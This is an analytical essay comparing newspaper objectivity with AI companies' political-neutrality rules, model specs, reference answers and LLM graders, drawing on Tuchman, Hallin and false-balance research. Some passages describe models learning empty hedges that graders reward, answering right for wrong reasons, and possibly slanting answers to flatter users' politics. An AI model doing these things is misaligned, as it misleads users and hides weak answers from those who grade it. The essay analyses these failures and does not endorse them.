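The third reason is that people of all kinds use the product. OpenAI wrote in July 2025 that millions of people use ChatGPT every day, across cultures, professions and political perspectives, and that it had held feedback sessions with users and civil society groups from across the spectrum. This is the public-spirited version of the commercial motive that Gentzkow and colleagues attribute to newspaper publishers. Either motive would lead to the same behaviour, so we can't tell from OpenAI's behaviour which one it acted on.

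### Government customers and political critics

Outsiders tend to suspect less flattering motives. In July 2025, President Trump signed an order barring "woke" AI from federal contracts. Briefly's *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* reproduces a press report suggesting that the timing of OpenAI's October paper on bias "may not be coincidental", because the federal government is the technology industry's biggest buyer.

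The dates only partly fit this suspicion. OpenAI wrote its objectivity rule in May 2024, more than a year before the order and under a different president, so government business cannot be where the rule came from. On 15 July 2025, eight days before Trump signed the order, OpenAI announced its work on measuring political bias. The company may have seen the order coming, so government business could still have affected how hard it worked on the test and how much it publicized the results.

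Fear of politicians is harder to dismiss, partly because OpenAI comes close to admitting it. The 2024 draft of the Spec listed "Reflect well on OpenAI" as one of three broad objectives. The 2025 revision replaced this with maintaining "OpenAI's license to operate", a goal that OpenAI listed again in March 2026. These goals apply to the whole Spec, which also covers bomb-making and medical advice, so they do not prove that OpenAI adopted political neutrality to placate anyone. Still, a company that needs the tolerance of whichever party wins the next election has an obvious reason not to take sides.

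The critics were influential, too. The Express Tribune names Elon Musk and the investor David Sacks among those who accused ChatGPT of a liberal slant, and Sacks became the White House's adviser on AI in January 2025. OpenAI deleted a promise of political neutrality that same month, which is strange if it simply wanted to appease them. Perhaps it decided the phrase would invite an argument over whether its models lived up to it, or perhaps it really was shortening a document.

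### One model for clients of every party

Selling access to a model is the part of the AI business that most resembles a wire service. The company sells the same product to clients of every political persuasion, so it has a reason to offer something that none of them finds offensive. A business can also write a system prompt that gives the model a viewpoint, much as the Wisconsin editors added partisan paragraphs to wire copy.

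A wire service would have had to pay to write and transmit a second version of each story. A language model, however, composes a new answer for each user anyway, so a Republican version costs practically no more than a neutral one. Saving money on copy therefore can't be why an assistant produces neutral text.

The wire comparison does explain the need for a default. A first-time ChatGPT user who asks about gun control has not mentioned a party, so the answer has to suit people of any politics. The reasoning is weaker for returning users. Constantin notes that the current Spec has guidance on using past chats and memories. These would often be enough to guess how someone votes, and an assistant could then slant its answers toward the user's politics without saying so. OpenAI rules this out by requiring an explicit instruction for any slant and by telling the model not to say what people want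 to hear. Since the technology makes personal slant easy, this part of the policy needs another explanation, such as concern for trust or autonomy, or embarrassment over chatbots that flatter their users.

### Advertisers and the mass market

Advertising played little part in the origin of the rule. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT only in 2026, nearly two years after the rule appeared. But the commercial argument about newspapers can apply without advertisers, because it requires only that each extra customer brings in money and that taking sides drives some customers away. Customers can bring in money through subscriptions and business contracts as well as through advertising.

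Schudson objected that taking sides can also attract customers, as it did for Hearst and Pulitzer. Suppose a slanted default would win an assistant five million users who enjoy it and lose eight million who don't. A newspaper would have had to accept both the gain and the loss, or neither. An assistant with a neutral default can keep the eight million and also serve many of the five million, who can ask for the slant they like. Even where partisanship sells, customisation therefore makes neutrality a better business choice for an AI company than it was for a publisher.

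The commercial argument is a reason to expect a neutral default, but it is not a measurement. Petrova could test it on thousands of newspapers, but there are only a few large AI developers, they sell in roughly the same market, and most adopted similar policies within a couple of years. OpenAI's posts of July and October 2025 contain no estimate of how many users a slanted assistant would lose.

Governments once used printing contracts to reward newspapers for loyalty to a party. The 2025 order instead makes neutrality a condition of federal contracts. Both arrangements give a company a financial reason to care what officials think of its politics. If an AI company is neutral because its largest customer demands it, the company may have to adopt that customer's definition of neutrality.

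Newspapers calmed their language decades before they stopped favouring their own party in the choice of news, whereas OpenAI covered both from the start of its work on measuring political bias. Its October 2025 definition of political bias has five parts, including amplifying the user's charged language and covering one side selectively where several legitimate views exist. This difference between the two histories is harder to attribute to the market. A century of criticism of the press had made selective coverage a familiar fault, and companies writing a rule in the 2020s could borrow what newspapers had learned slowly.

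### A rule written by the owner

Schudson argues that journalists turned a commercial habit into a duty partly out of solidarity with one another and partly because their superiors wanted control. The desire for control also explains the neutral default of AI assistants very well, but solidarity hardly explains it at all.

According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Model Spec, sets the boundaries and trains models to respect them, while developers and users direct the model's work within those boundaries. In 2024, OpenAI planned to use the first draft as guidelines for the researchers and trainers who shape its models through human feedback. This is stronger than the control editors had over junior reporters, whose copy they could correct, because training can alter the model's dispositions.

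The Spec also preserves the discretion that, according to Schudson, superiors like to keep for themselves. OpenAI explained in 2026 that benefiting humanity is its own goal and that it does not want models to pursue that goal autonomously. The model should follow the chain of command, even when some people might disagree with the result in a particular case.

Solidarity would require a group of people who share the norm and could defend it against their employers. Anyone at OpenAI may propose changes to the Spec, dozens of employees have written parts of it, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final text. But these people share an employer and work in different functions, including research, engineering, product, legal, communications and global affairs. OpenAI's communications staff help write the rule, whereas reporters in the 1920s adopted objectivity partly to distinguish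 themselves from publicity agents.

The contrast is only partial. The editors who adopted the Canons of Journalism were bosses too, though they came from many newspapers and mostly did not own them. AI companies could develop a similar shared standard. OpenAI has put the Spec in the public domain so that others can reuse it, and has said that it hopes to support shared definitions of objectivity across the industry. Microsoft published its own rulebook in September 2026. So far, though, each company writes its own rule and can change it without asking the others.

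For now, developers borrow their professional ideals from other occupations. OpenAI traces its principle to frameworks that stress fairness, balance and "the minimization of editorial bias", and Anthropic cites the judge and the civil servant. In those occupations, however, professional norms give people some independence from their employers. A civil servant can tell a minister that an instruction is improper, and a reporter who won't slant a story can appeal to colleagues, go to the union or take a job at another paper. A model has no such colleagues and can't move to another employer. Anthropic tells Claude that it may refuse seriously unethical requests, even from Anthropic, but Anthropic also trains the model that would have to refuse.

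The closest newspaper precedent is therefore Adolph Ochs's promise of 1896, not the Canons of 1923. An owner's promise can be sincere and somewhat binding, because customers and critics will notice if he breaks it. OpenAI has gone beyond stating a general aim and pledged never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. Mowshowitz found that the set of principles containing this pledge was unchanged in the October 2026 version.

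The pledge covers edits to an assistant's hidden instructions, the quickest way for an owner to slant it. It does not stop OpenAI from revising what objectivity means, and the company revises the Spec often. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record four updates between September 2025 and August 2026, including one that clarified how models should treat false or unsupported premises. The reorganisation around five values followed in October. OpenAI consults the public about such changes. About a thousand people reviewed proposed rules and the model's behaviour in its early pilot studies, which the company acknowledged did not yet reflect broad perspectives. Participants could comment on a rule but could not stop OpenAI from adopting it.

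## How newsrooms and AI developers produce an impersonal voice

The Canons of Journalism called for news free from opinion or bias, but a reporter on deadline needs specific steps to follow. AI developers have a similar problem, because they must turn the goal of neutrality into examples and scores that a training program can use. Newsrooms and developers have each worked out procedures that produce neutral-sounding text. We can compare these procedures by applying them to the question of whether the minimum wage should be raised.

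### The wage question in a newsroom

In the late 1960s, the sociologist Gaye Tuchman studied newsroom procedures at a morning newspaper with a circulation of about 250,000 and a television station in the same city. For a little over two years, she sat in the newsrooms, went out with reporters and followed their stories through editing ("Making News by Doing Work", Tuchman, 1973). "Objectivity as Strategic Ritual" (Tuchman, 1972) presents her conclusions about objectivity.

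Suppose that a state senator of that time wants to raise the minimum wage from $1.60 an hour to $2, and an editor at a paper like the one Tuchman studied assigns the story for the next morning. The procedures in this example are the ones she observed. Readers will not see that the editor has already chosen to cover a senator's proposal, though the paper could have reported on what local dishwashers earn without waiting for one.

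The senator says the increase would lift 20,000 families out of poverty. The reporters Tuchman studied verified what they could, for instance by phoning the registry office to check whether a couple was married. But nobody can look up the effect of a law that has not passed. The reporter can establish only that the senator said it, and Tuchman found that journalists accept "X said A" as a fact even when A is false.

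Printing only the senator's claim would look like favouring him, so the reporter calls someone who will contradict it. In Tuchman's own example, a Democratic senator claims that the Soviet Union is ahead in developing a certain missile, and the reporter gets a denial from the Republican secretary of defense. In the wage story, the head of the restaurant owners' association says the bill would destroy 5,000 jobs. The reporter can now leave readers to decide who is right without having checked either figure. Readers don't know that he chose the restaurant owners over an economist, or that he never called a union that wanted $2.50.

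Tuchman doubted that this helps readers decide. In her example of a dispute over missiles, a committee chairman, a peace campaigner and a presidential spokesman later join in. By then five people have made claims that nobody can verify, and she thought readers would tend to choose the version that suited them.

Next the reporter adds evidence, so that his descriptions do not seem to rest on his opinion. One editor agreed that an obituary could call a man an exceptional musician because he had played with the bandleader John Philip Sousa. In the wage story, the reporter chooses which figure readers see. He might give the number of people in the state who earn the minimum, which makes the bill look important, or the number of restaurants that closed last year, which makes it look risky.

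Reporters don't need evidence for statements that everyone in the newsroom already believes. Tuchman retells a story about John F. Kennedy covering the 1945 British election as a novice reporter for Hearst's news service. He correctly predicted that Winston Churchill's party would lose, and Hearst promptly accused him of being out of his mind. In the wage story, the reporter may write without a source that employers will pass the cost on to customers. Readers can't tell that he assumed this but checked the sentence next to it.

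Quotation marks let reporters keep themselves out of a story entirely. Tuchman describes a story about an apartment building that had been without heat for days in freezing weather. The landlord claimed repairs were under way. An editor went to the building, found nobody working on the boiler and added this to the story. The editor's superior still wanted more tenants quoted before printing it, partly for fear of a libel suit.

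Quotations can also carry the reporter's own opinion. After a tense meeting between a priest and a federal prosecutor, one reporter questioned the priest until he called the prosecutor rude. The reporter told Tuchman that he wanted the priest to say it so that he himself would not have to. Another reporter sympathised with an anti-draft rally that his editors disliked. He filled his report with phrases from the speeches that he agreed with, quoting them without identifying the speakers. The editors praised his work and kept sending him to demonstrations. In the same way, a reporter who thinks $1.60 an hour is a disgrace can interview dishwashers until one of them says so.

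The reporter then has to decide what comes first. Newspapers put the most important facts at the top, and Tuchman considered this the hardest procedure for a reporter to defend, because he cannot attribute the choice to anyone else. If a critic objects that the wage story opens with the 20,000 families rather than the 5,000 jobs, the reporter can appeal only to "news judgement", the professional sense of what matters. The reporter at the draft rally began with the size of the crowd and the number of draft cards torn up. He thought an afternoon paper was biased because it began with an outbreak of violence, but that paper's reporter could equally have claimed to be putting the hard facts first.

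Finally, the paper keeps comment apart from news. It can endorse the $2 wage on its editorial page and print a reporter's interpretation among the news if it labels the piece "news analysis". Tuchman asked journalists how an analysis differed from an objective story. They had more trouble with this question than with any other she asked in two years. One editor talked for ten minutes without getting to the point, then said that an analysis contained value judgements, but he could not say how many it took for a story to need the label.

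### Protection for the reporter

Tuchman explains these habits as a way for journalists to protect themselves, and compares their appeals to objectivity with a peasant's wearing garlic to ward off evil spirits. A story passes up a chain of editors, each of whom guesses what the next one wants, and a reprimand can affect a reporter's promotion. If editors have to rewrite too many stories, the delivery trucks leave late and readers may buy a rival paper. Libel suits are rare, but they cost money and take staff away from work to appear in court. A reporter who has quoted both sides can answer a critic by pointing to the quotation marks.

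She calls the procedures rituals, meaning routines that have little or only indirect bearing on the goal they are meant to serve, even if they are the best method anyone knows. Her example is the nineteenth-century practice of bleeding patients to cure a fever. Doctors who bled patients were not necessarily cynical, and she does not argue that reporters are. She claims that following the reporting procedures has no clear connection to reaching the truth. The wage story could satisfy every one of them even if the senator and the restaurant owners were both badly wrong.

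Her evidence comes from a single city and overrepresents disputes, because editors gave many reasons when they disliked a story and few when they liked one. This probably makes the newsroom look more defensive than it usually was. But it is hard to attribute the draft-rally case to these limitations, because the reporter used the procedure to put his opinions into the paper and his editors took the result as proof that he had kept them out.

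### The missing byline

The wage story might not name the reporter who wrote it. Zvi Reich's *Constrained authors* (2010) traces the history of bylines, the printed names of reporters, in *The New York Times* and *The Times* of London. At first both papers avoided bylines, which preserved an anonymous and authoritative voice. Then they used credits that promoted the organisation, such as "staff writer" or the name of a news agency. Later they named a few favoured reporters, and eventually almost everyone. According to *Researcher reveals newspapers' historic resistance to granting reporters' bylines* (2010), Reich examined more than 12,000 articles and found that the process took over 70 years.

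Anonymity was a deliberate policy. Daniel Stone, who has charted the paper's bylines, quotes Adolph Ochs's belief that "the business of the paper must be absolutely impersonal". Pressure from reporters who wanted public credit helped end the policy. In Reich's view, bylines made the news look like "an imperfect, all too human account of reality". They also let readers recognize a reporter from one story to the next, so a reader who noticed that one reporter always opened wage stories with the jobs at risk could take that into account.

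Assistants are close to the second of these arrangements. An answer about the minimum wage appears under a product's name, much like an article credited to a "staff writer". The people who wrote the example answers and the grading instructions are not named.

### The wage question at an AI company

An assistant answers the wage question in seconds, and no editor reads the answer before the user does, so the company's staff have to make judgements about whole classes of questions in advance.

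AI developers start from a written rule, such as OpenAI's or Anthropic's default of not taking sides on contested political questions. To apply it, someone has to decide whether a question is about facts, values or both. A user who asks whether the minimum wage should be raised is asking about both. How many jobs the increase would eliminate is a factual question, though a difficult one. Whether higher pay for most low-wage workers is worth the loss of some jobs is a question of values.

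Forum AI, which evaluates other companies' models, has published an unusually detailed procedure for judging whether an answer is neutral. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a flowchart, built from interviews with senior experts, that sorts each prompt by type before anyone judges the answer. For a "should" question, a neutral answer presents the positions in balance and does not steer the user. If a user asks for the case against a higher wage, the neutral response is to write it rather than refuse. If the question contains a false premise, the answer must correct it without overcorrecting. Two experts who labelled answers separately reached an agreement of 0.72, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Senior experts settled their disagreements. Where thoughtful experts still differed, Forum AI asked a larger group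 and, if necessary, took a majority vote, and the final label does not record the minority view.

The developer also needs examples of good answers. OpenAI's Model Spec pairs a few good answers with bad ones on difficult requests. In one pair, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The assistant supplies the plan in the good answer, but in the bad one it first asks the user to justify the business ethically. For its work on political bias, OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, each in five versions from charged liberal to charged conservative, with reference answers to show what objectivity should look like. Whoever writes such an answer on the minimum wage has to decide, as reporters have long done, whether pay or jobs come first and which studies to mention. OpenAI does not say in its post who wrote the reference answers.

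### Grading and training

Developers have thousands of answers to check, so they increasingly use another model to grade them. OpenAI gave its GPT-5 thinking model detailed instructions for penalising political bias, and staff revised them until the scores looked reliable against the reference answers. The grader marks answers down for covering an issue one-sidedly, using charged language, dismissing the user's viewpoint, presenting a political opinion as the model's own, or refusing to engage without good reason. Even the reference answers did not get a perfect score, and we cannot tell from the score alone whether their writers fell short of the standard or the grader was stricter than its designers.

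Graders can interpret the same rule differently. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues gave three models the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec and asked them whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with it. Any two graders agreed about 70% of the time. Corrected for chance, agreement among all three was 0.42, which is moderate. Much of the disagreement came from different interpretations of the same principles. The researchers designed the questions to force a choice between two good values, so graders would probably agree more on everyday requests.

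The method of combining graders' verdicts mattered even more. Zhang and colleagues looked at the questions on which the OpenAI models' answers differed most. They found all five models at fault on 9.7% of these questions when a majority of graders had to object, and on 49.4% when one objection was enough. Someone at a company that uses several graders must choose between such methods, and users will not be told about the choice.

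Zhang and colleagues also found very different answers that all complied with the Spec, which suggests that it is too coarse to separate better answers from worse ones. For example, an answer that opens with workers' pay and one that opens with lost jobs might both comply. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that where principles conflict or leave gaps, annotators and training algorithms have considerable discretion over which answer ranks higher.

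Training then makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Suppose an answer that calls a wage increase long overdue scores 2 out of 10, and an answer that sets out both sides scores 8. After many rounds of training on many topics, the model will tend to set out both sides, even on topics that training didn't cover.

A score does not record the reasons for it. If an answer scores 8 for its careful evidence but also contains the phrase "this is a complex issue", training makes both more likely. *Optimization Is Not All You Need* (2026) criticises this kind of scoring as numerical objectivity that "displaces discretionary judgment", an idea it takes from the historian Theodore Porter.

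 People still use discretion when they write the grader's instructions, but it is harder to find afterwards.

Published accounts give less detail about training. OpenAI says it leaves the exact training recipe out of its Model Spec because methods may change while the intended behaviour stays the same. It also omits some internal policy distinctions. It does explain why its models fall short of the Spec. For example, training can lag behind a revision, and a model can produce the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then go wrong on unfamiliar questions.

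Anthropic has trained Claude for even-handedness since early 2024, according to Fortune (2025). According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), the principle comes from Claude's constitution, and "character training" rewards answers that reflect a chosen set of values and traits. The update omits the number of political examples and how much even-handedness counts when it conflicts with another trait.

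Anthropic adds instructions on political neutrality to the system prompt for every conversation on Claude.ai. It also tests each model for neutrality before launch. A model that defends one position at length and gives the opposing one a single sentence would score poorly. Anthropic has published the test and its data, so outsiders can repeat it, but its account does not specify what score would stop a launch.

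### How far the parallel holds

Like reporters, AI developers answer to critics and superiors, though they don't have a newspaper's delivery deadlines. *Optimization Is Not All You Need* argues that a model which produces hate speech or refuses the terms of a question is a corporate liability, and that alignment is largely an economic project to make models safe for business customers. Political criticism adds pressure. Fortune reported that David Sacks had accused Anthropic of pushing liberal ideology, and that the company had to defend its neutrality. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic published a test of whether Claude treats opposing views with equal depth and quality of analysis. A company can cite such a test to defend its neutrality, much as a reporter can point to quotation marks to defend a story's objectivity.

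That makes the test strategic in Tuchman's sense, but not necessarily a ritual, because comparing the answers each side receives is a fairly direct way to check balance. It is a poor way to check accuracy.

Attribution is where the newspaper has a clearer advantage. A reader of the wage story knows which senator predicted that 20,000 families would escape poverty, and can hold him to it later. An assistant might write that supporters expect less poverty and opponents expect fewer jobs. No particular supporter need ever have said this in those terms, because the model has produced a synthesis from patterns in a great deal of text. Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez (2026), in *FAccT-Checked*, divide editorial authority into the right to decide what appears, recognition as a legitimate source of knowledge, and responsibility for the result. A newspaper's attribution shifts responsibility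 for a claim to a named speaker. "Supporters argue" shifts it to nobody in particular. (The draft-rally reporter, who quoted speakers without naming them, did much the same.)

If an assistant searches the web and links its job estimate to a study, the user can open the study, which a newspaper reader in 1970 could not easily do. But the model or its search system still has to choose the study, just as the reporter chose whom to phone. OpenAI left web search out of its test for political bias because separate systems retrieve and select the sources. In a test by Anthropic, Claude searched the web more than 90% of the time when users asked about the 2026 midterm elections, but the result does not show whether it chose good sources.

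Forum AI has tried to grade the choice of sources. Its automated judge sorts each cited source into one of six types, such as scholarly, journalistic or think tank, and flags outlets under state control. Its type labels matched the experts' fairly closely. Two AI coding agents that had to devise their own standards did much worse, and one of them identified bad sources barely better than chance. But even the expert-guided judge would give the same type label to a think tank that favours a higher minimum wage and one that opposes it, although their studies might point in opposite directions. A source's type also does not show whether the source supports the sentence that cites it. Forum AI is still developing its check on factual accuracy.

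Hedges such as "some argue" and "this is a complex issue" come closest to ritual in Tuchman's sense. They are easy to produce and protect the company from a charge of taking sides, but they can leave the user knowing nothing new. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* contains direct evidence that such hedges can pass as even-handed. Anthropic had a second model, GPT-5, regrade a sample of 250 prompts. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them merely acknowledged that the issue was complex and that people had different perspectives. Claude gave the same pairs lower grades.

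Forum AI's standards require talk of nuance to have complex content behind it. They also penalise lopsided attribution, as when an answer reports that economists "have found" job losses but that activists "claim" higher incomes. A hedge can be tested by deleting it. Removing "this is a complex issue" from an answer on the minimum wage loses nothing, but the user would be worse informed without a statement that estimates of job losses depend on how large the increase is and how high local wages already are.

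A newspaper editor can cut an empty "some argue" from one story. During AI training, a grader that accepts the phrase rewards it every time it appears, and the model then learns to use it in answers on subjects that nobody at the company has checked.

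## Who decides which questions have two sides

Before a reporter phones the other side or an AI assistant sets out the main views, someone has to decide that the question has more than one side. Editors don't ask for a quotation in favour of arson, for example, because they don't treat it as a question with two sides. The procedures Tuchman observed and the grading instructions at AI companies both come after this decision, and readers seldom see anyone make it.

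### Hallin's three spheres

In *The "Uncensored War"* (1986), a study of American coverage of Vietnam, the communication scholar Daniel Hallin described how journalists decide which questions have two sides. He drew three nested regions. The innermost, the sphere of consensus, contains the values journalists assume everyone shares, which they may openly celebrate and feel no duty to balance with opposing views. Around it is the sphere of legitimate controversy, which includes elections and congressional debates, where journalists think they must hear both sides. Outside that is the sphere of deviance, which contains the people and views journalists consider unworthy of a hearing and therefore ignore, expose or condemn. Hallin pointed out that the Federal Communications Commission, which used to require broadcasters to treat controversial issues fairly, told them it did not intend the requirement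 to give Communists airtime.

Balance therefore applies only in the middle region. The reporter on the minimum wage story could follow every newsroom procedure without calling anyone who wanted to abolish private employers.

Questions can also move between spheres, as the Vietnam War did. Early television coverage mostly supported the war, and criticism on the news grew as politicians and officials in Washington began to disagree with one another. Protesters had raised many of the same objections years earlier, when television tended to treat them as a threat to order. Hallin's book challenged a belief common among the war's supporters, which he describes in the interview *The Media and War*, that America could have won but lost the will to persist, largely because of what the media showed.

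The spheres describe where journalists put a question, which may not be where it belongs. To call a placement wrong, we need a standard from outside the newsroom. For questions of fact, that standard is the evidence. Questions of value have no equivalent, so critics usually point to informed people who disagree, or to affected people whom nobody asked. Journalists can present a settled question as open, or make the opposite mistake.

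### Settled matters presented as open

On 9 February 1950, Senator Joseph McCarthy told an audience in Wheeling, West Virginia, that he had a list of Communists in the State Department. A local reporter gave the number as 205. Within days McCarthy was saying 57, and later that month he told the Senate about 81 cases. Newspapers printed the charges because it was true that a senator had made them.

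Edwin Bayley, who had covered McCarthy for the *Milwaukee Journal*, studied this reporting in *Joe McCarthy and the Press* (1981). McCarthy understood newsroom routines and liked to release a charge just before a deadline, when reporters had no time to check it or reach the accused. The denial came a day later and put the charge back in the headlines.

Nobody could prove that the State Department employed no Communists. But McCarthy claimed to have a list, and reporters could have established from clippings, without access to secret files, that its length kept changing. The *Milwaukee Journal* eventually put bracketed corrections in its stories about him. Most papers relied instead on printing the denial, from which readers could learn only that the accused disagreed.

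Climate change is the best-measured case. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff's *Balance as Bias* (2004) examined a random sample of 636 articles about global warming published between 1988 and 2002 in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post*, the *Los Angeles Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*. Of the articles coded for the cause of warming, 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to it and the view that natural fluctuations explain it entirely. Another 35% mentioned both views but emphasised the human contribution. About 6% covered only the human contribution, and another 6% mostly doubted that contribution.

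The Boykoffs found that the papers emphasised the human contribution at first and shifted towards giving both sides equal attention from about 1990, by which time opponents of regulation were supplying reporters with a second side to quote. The science was less certain in 1988 than in 2002, which makes the result look worse, because the papers moved towards balance while the evidence was getting stronger.

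The Boykoffs also coded how articles treated proposals for action and found that more than three-quarters were balanced. They counted this as a departure from scientists' calls for immediate, mandatory cuts in emissions. This balance is harder to accept as an error, because how quickly to cut emissions, and at whose expense, depends partly on values, which climate scientists have no special authority to settle. An article could therefore be right to balance proposals for action even if it was wrong to balance views on the cause of warming.

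American papers later largely stopped treating climate science as a question with two sides. McAllister and colleagues (2021), in *Balance as Bias, Resolute on the Retreat?*, examined nearly 5,000 articles from five countries, including the United States, and judged that about 90% of those from 2005 to 2019 represented the science accurately. In 2018 the BBC told its staff that they no more needed a climate denier for impartiality than they needed someone to dispute a football score after the referee had spoken. On climate, an international panel acts as the referee by publishing long assessments of the evidence, but most disputes that reach a newsroom have no such panel.

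### What false balance does to readers

False balance can mislead readers. Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, randomly assigned 327 people to read an article that gave both sides of the discredited claim that vaccines cause autism, one that gave only one side, or one about something unrelated. Those who read both sides were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism and more likely to think that experts were divided.

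Telling readers how many experts take each side may not undo the effect of quoting one expert from each. Koehler (2016) tested this in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* He showed all participants a complete count of how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue. Half also read comments from one expert on each side. Those participants perceived less agreement among the experts and distinguished less clearly between issues with a strong consensus and issues without one, even though the count gave them all the information they needed to discount the comments.

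*When Fairness is Flawed* (Imundo and Rapp, 2022) found that giving a climate sceptic equal space lowered readers' estimates of scientific agreement, and that an explicit statement about the weight of the evidence reduced this effect. Koehler had less success with counts, so a sentence that tells readers what a count means may work better than the count alone. These experiments used short texts and questioned readers almost immediately, so they don't establish how long either effect lasts. But they do suggest that an accurate sentence about the consensus only partly corrects the false impression, and that it is safer not to present the issue as a debate at all.

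Martin Baron, a former executive editor of *The Washington Post*, accepts the complaint about false balance but denies that objectivity is to blame. In *We want objective judges and doctors. Why not journalists too?* (2023), he returns to Lippmann's idea of objectivity as a method, in which a reporter begins with an open mind, investigates thoroughly and then states plainly what the evidence supports, even when it supports one side. On this view, the papers that gave equal space to climate sceptics were not objective enough. Baron's argument defends the method well, but it is a weaker defence of the textbook rule, which reporters could satisfy most easily by adding a second quotation.

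### Open matters presented as settled

The opposite error is harder to notice, because nothing on the page shows that a side is missing. Lippmann and his colleague Charles Merz documented an instance in *A Test of the News* (1920). They read some 3,000 items about Russia that *The New York Times* had printed in the three years after the revolution of March 1917. To avoid arguing about politics, they checked the coverage only against facts that nobody disputed by 1920, such as that the Bolsheviks were still in power. Over two years, the paper had reported 91 times that the regime was about to fall or had fallen. It had reported three times that Lenin and Trotsky had fled, three times that Lenin was in prison, and once that he was dead.

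Lippmann and Merz blamed the hopes and fears of the New York Times's reporters and editors, and did not accuse the paper of lying. The staff were so sure the Bolsheviks could not last that each new rumour seemed to confirm their belief. Whether the regime would survive was an open question, but the paper had placed its collapse in the sphere of consensus.

The consensus often comes from officials. For *Reporters and Officials* (1973), Leon Sigal counted the sources of 2,850 front-page stories in *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* between 1949 and 1969. American federal officials made up 46.5% of the sources. Adding foreign, state and local officials brings the total to 78%, compared with about 14% for Americans outside government. Most of the information also came through routine channels, such as press conferences and official releases. A reporter who balanced two of these sources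 would usually be balancing one official against another.

W. Lance Bennett's *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* (1990) proposes that journalists match the range of views in the news to the range of views in mainstream government debate. This "indexing" hypothesis predicts that critics of a policy will appear in the paper while Congress is arguing over it and disappear when Congress stops, even if the public still agrees with them. Bennett tested it on *The New York Times*'s coverage of American aid to the Contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's government in the 1980s. Opposing opinions in the paper declined when congressional opposition collapsed in 1986, although polls continued to show that most Americans opposed the aid.

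Bennett himself gave a respectable defence of indexing. Voters elect officials to argue on their behalf, and officials can act on what they say, so it is reasonable in a democracy to give them a privileged voice. He thought this defence failed when officials were behaving improperly, or when official debate excluded a stable majority of the public, as it did in the Contra case.

*When the Press Fails* (Bennett, Lawrence and Livingston, 2007) examines news coverage of the Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. After photographs from the prison became public in 2004, the administration described what had happened there as abuse by a few soldiers, and for months few prominent Democrats called it anything else. *The Washington Post* used "abuse" as the main label in about four-fifths of its news articles on Abu Ghraib, and "torture" in about 3%. Whether American policy had permitted torture was an open question,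 and the choice of label largely settled it. *Fighting Objectivity* (1992), which draws on Hallin, looks for the same effect in newspapers' vocabulary during the Persian Gulf War.

Ida B. Wells encountered this error long before anyone wrote objectivity into a code. In 1892 a white mob in Memphis lynched three Black men, one of them her friend, after a conflict involving a rival white grocer. White newspapers generally explained lynching as a response to rape. Wells, who edited a Black newspaper in the city, wrote that nobody there believed this, and a mob destroyed her office. She then went through the *Chicago Tribune*'s records of lynchings and reported in *Southern Horrors* (1892) that of 728 Black people killed by mobs in eight years, only a third had even been accused of rape. She took her evidence from white newspapers so that white readers could not dismiss it.

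David Mindich retells Ida B. Wells's story in *Just the Facts* (1998) as a case against balance. *The New York Times* condemned both lynching and the rapes that supposedly provoked it, so its editorials seemed to take a middle position between two evils. They did not examine whether the mob's accusation was true. In 1894 the paper called Wells "slanderous and nasty-minded". By Lippmann's later standard of documented claims and stated sources, she was a far better reporter than the people who insulted her.

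### The view from nowhere

Jay Rosen, a journalism professor at New York University, gave what these critics dislike its best-known name, "the view from nowhere." He took it from the title of the philosopher Thomas Nagel's 1986 book about how a person with a particular perspective can form an objective picture of a world that includes that person. Nagel thought it worthwhile to try to step back from one's own perspective, though nobody can do so completely. Rosen applied the phrase to journalists who claim to have done so. In a 2010 essay on his blog, PressThink, he described their stance as a bid for trust. The reporter places himself halfway between two camps, advertises that he has no view of his own, and asks readers to believe him for that reason.

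Rosen objects to the claim to authority, not to checking facts or listening to opponents. He has also applied Hallin's spheres to that claim. He argues that assigning a question to a sphere is a political act, but that journalists who believe they have no politics can't defend the assignment or even notice that they made it. Before the internet, readers who disagreed with the assignment mostly had no way of finding one another.

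Wesley Lowery, who had covered police shootings for *The Washington Post*, wrote in *A Reckoning Over Objectivity, Led by Black Journalists* (2020) that white reporters and their mostly white bosses had decided almost alone what counted as objective truth. He argued that neutral journalism rests on a "pyramid of subjective decision-making" about which stories to cover, whom to call and what to leave out. He wanted reporters to aim for fairness and accuracy and to say plainly what they find, as in "the police shot someone".

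Lewis Raven Wallace reached a similar view from a more personal conflict. In January 2017, while he was a reporter for the public radio programme *Marketplace*, he wrote on his own blog that objectivity was dead. He argued that, as a transgender man, he could not be neutral about whether people like him should have rights. *Marketplace* fired him, saying that its staff may not publicly take political positions. His book *The View from Somewhere* (2019) describes earlier journalists, including Wells, whose standpoint helped them see what their neutral colleagues had missed.

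A. G. Sulzberger, the publisher of *The New York Times*, replied to such critics in *Journalism's Essential Value* (2023). He prefers the word "independence", meaning following the facts wherever they lead, even when readers, sources or colleagues dislike the result. He too rejects false balance, but he worries that a reporter who begins with moral certainty will stop looking for evidence against it. The historian David Greenberg, in *The War on Objectivity in American Journalism* (2022), argues that the critics attack a caricature, because good reporters never understood objectivity as taking dictation from both sides. Many editors responded to McCarthy by allowing more interpretation in the news without giving up the ideal of objectivity, which gives Greenberg some support.

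Lowery and Baron agree more than their titles suggest. Both want reporters to investigate and then state the result without euphemism. They differ over whether a newsroom can correct its own assumptions by effort or needs people who do not share them. The old cases support each of them in part. Wells knew the rape story was false in Memphis because she knew the lynching victims, while editors in New York, however open-minded, had not checked it. But the *Times* staff who kept reporting the Bolsheviks' fall also had a standpoint, and it misled them. Wells and Lippmann both used counts to check what newspapers had reported.

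### Facts and values in a behaviour specification

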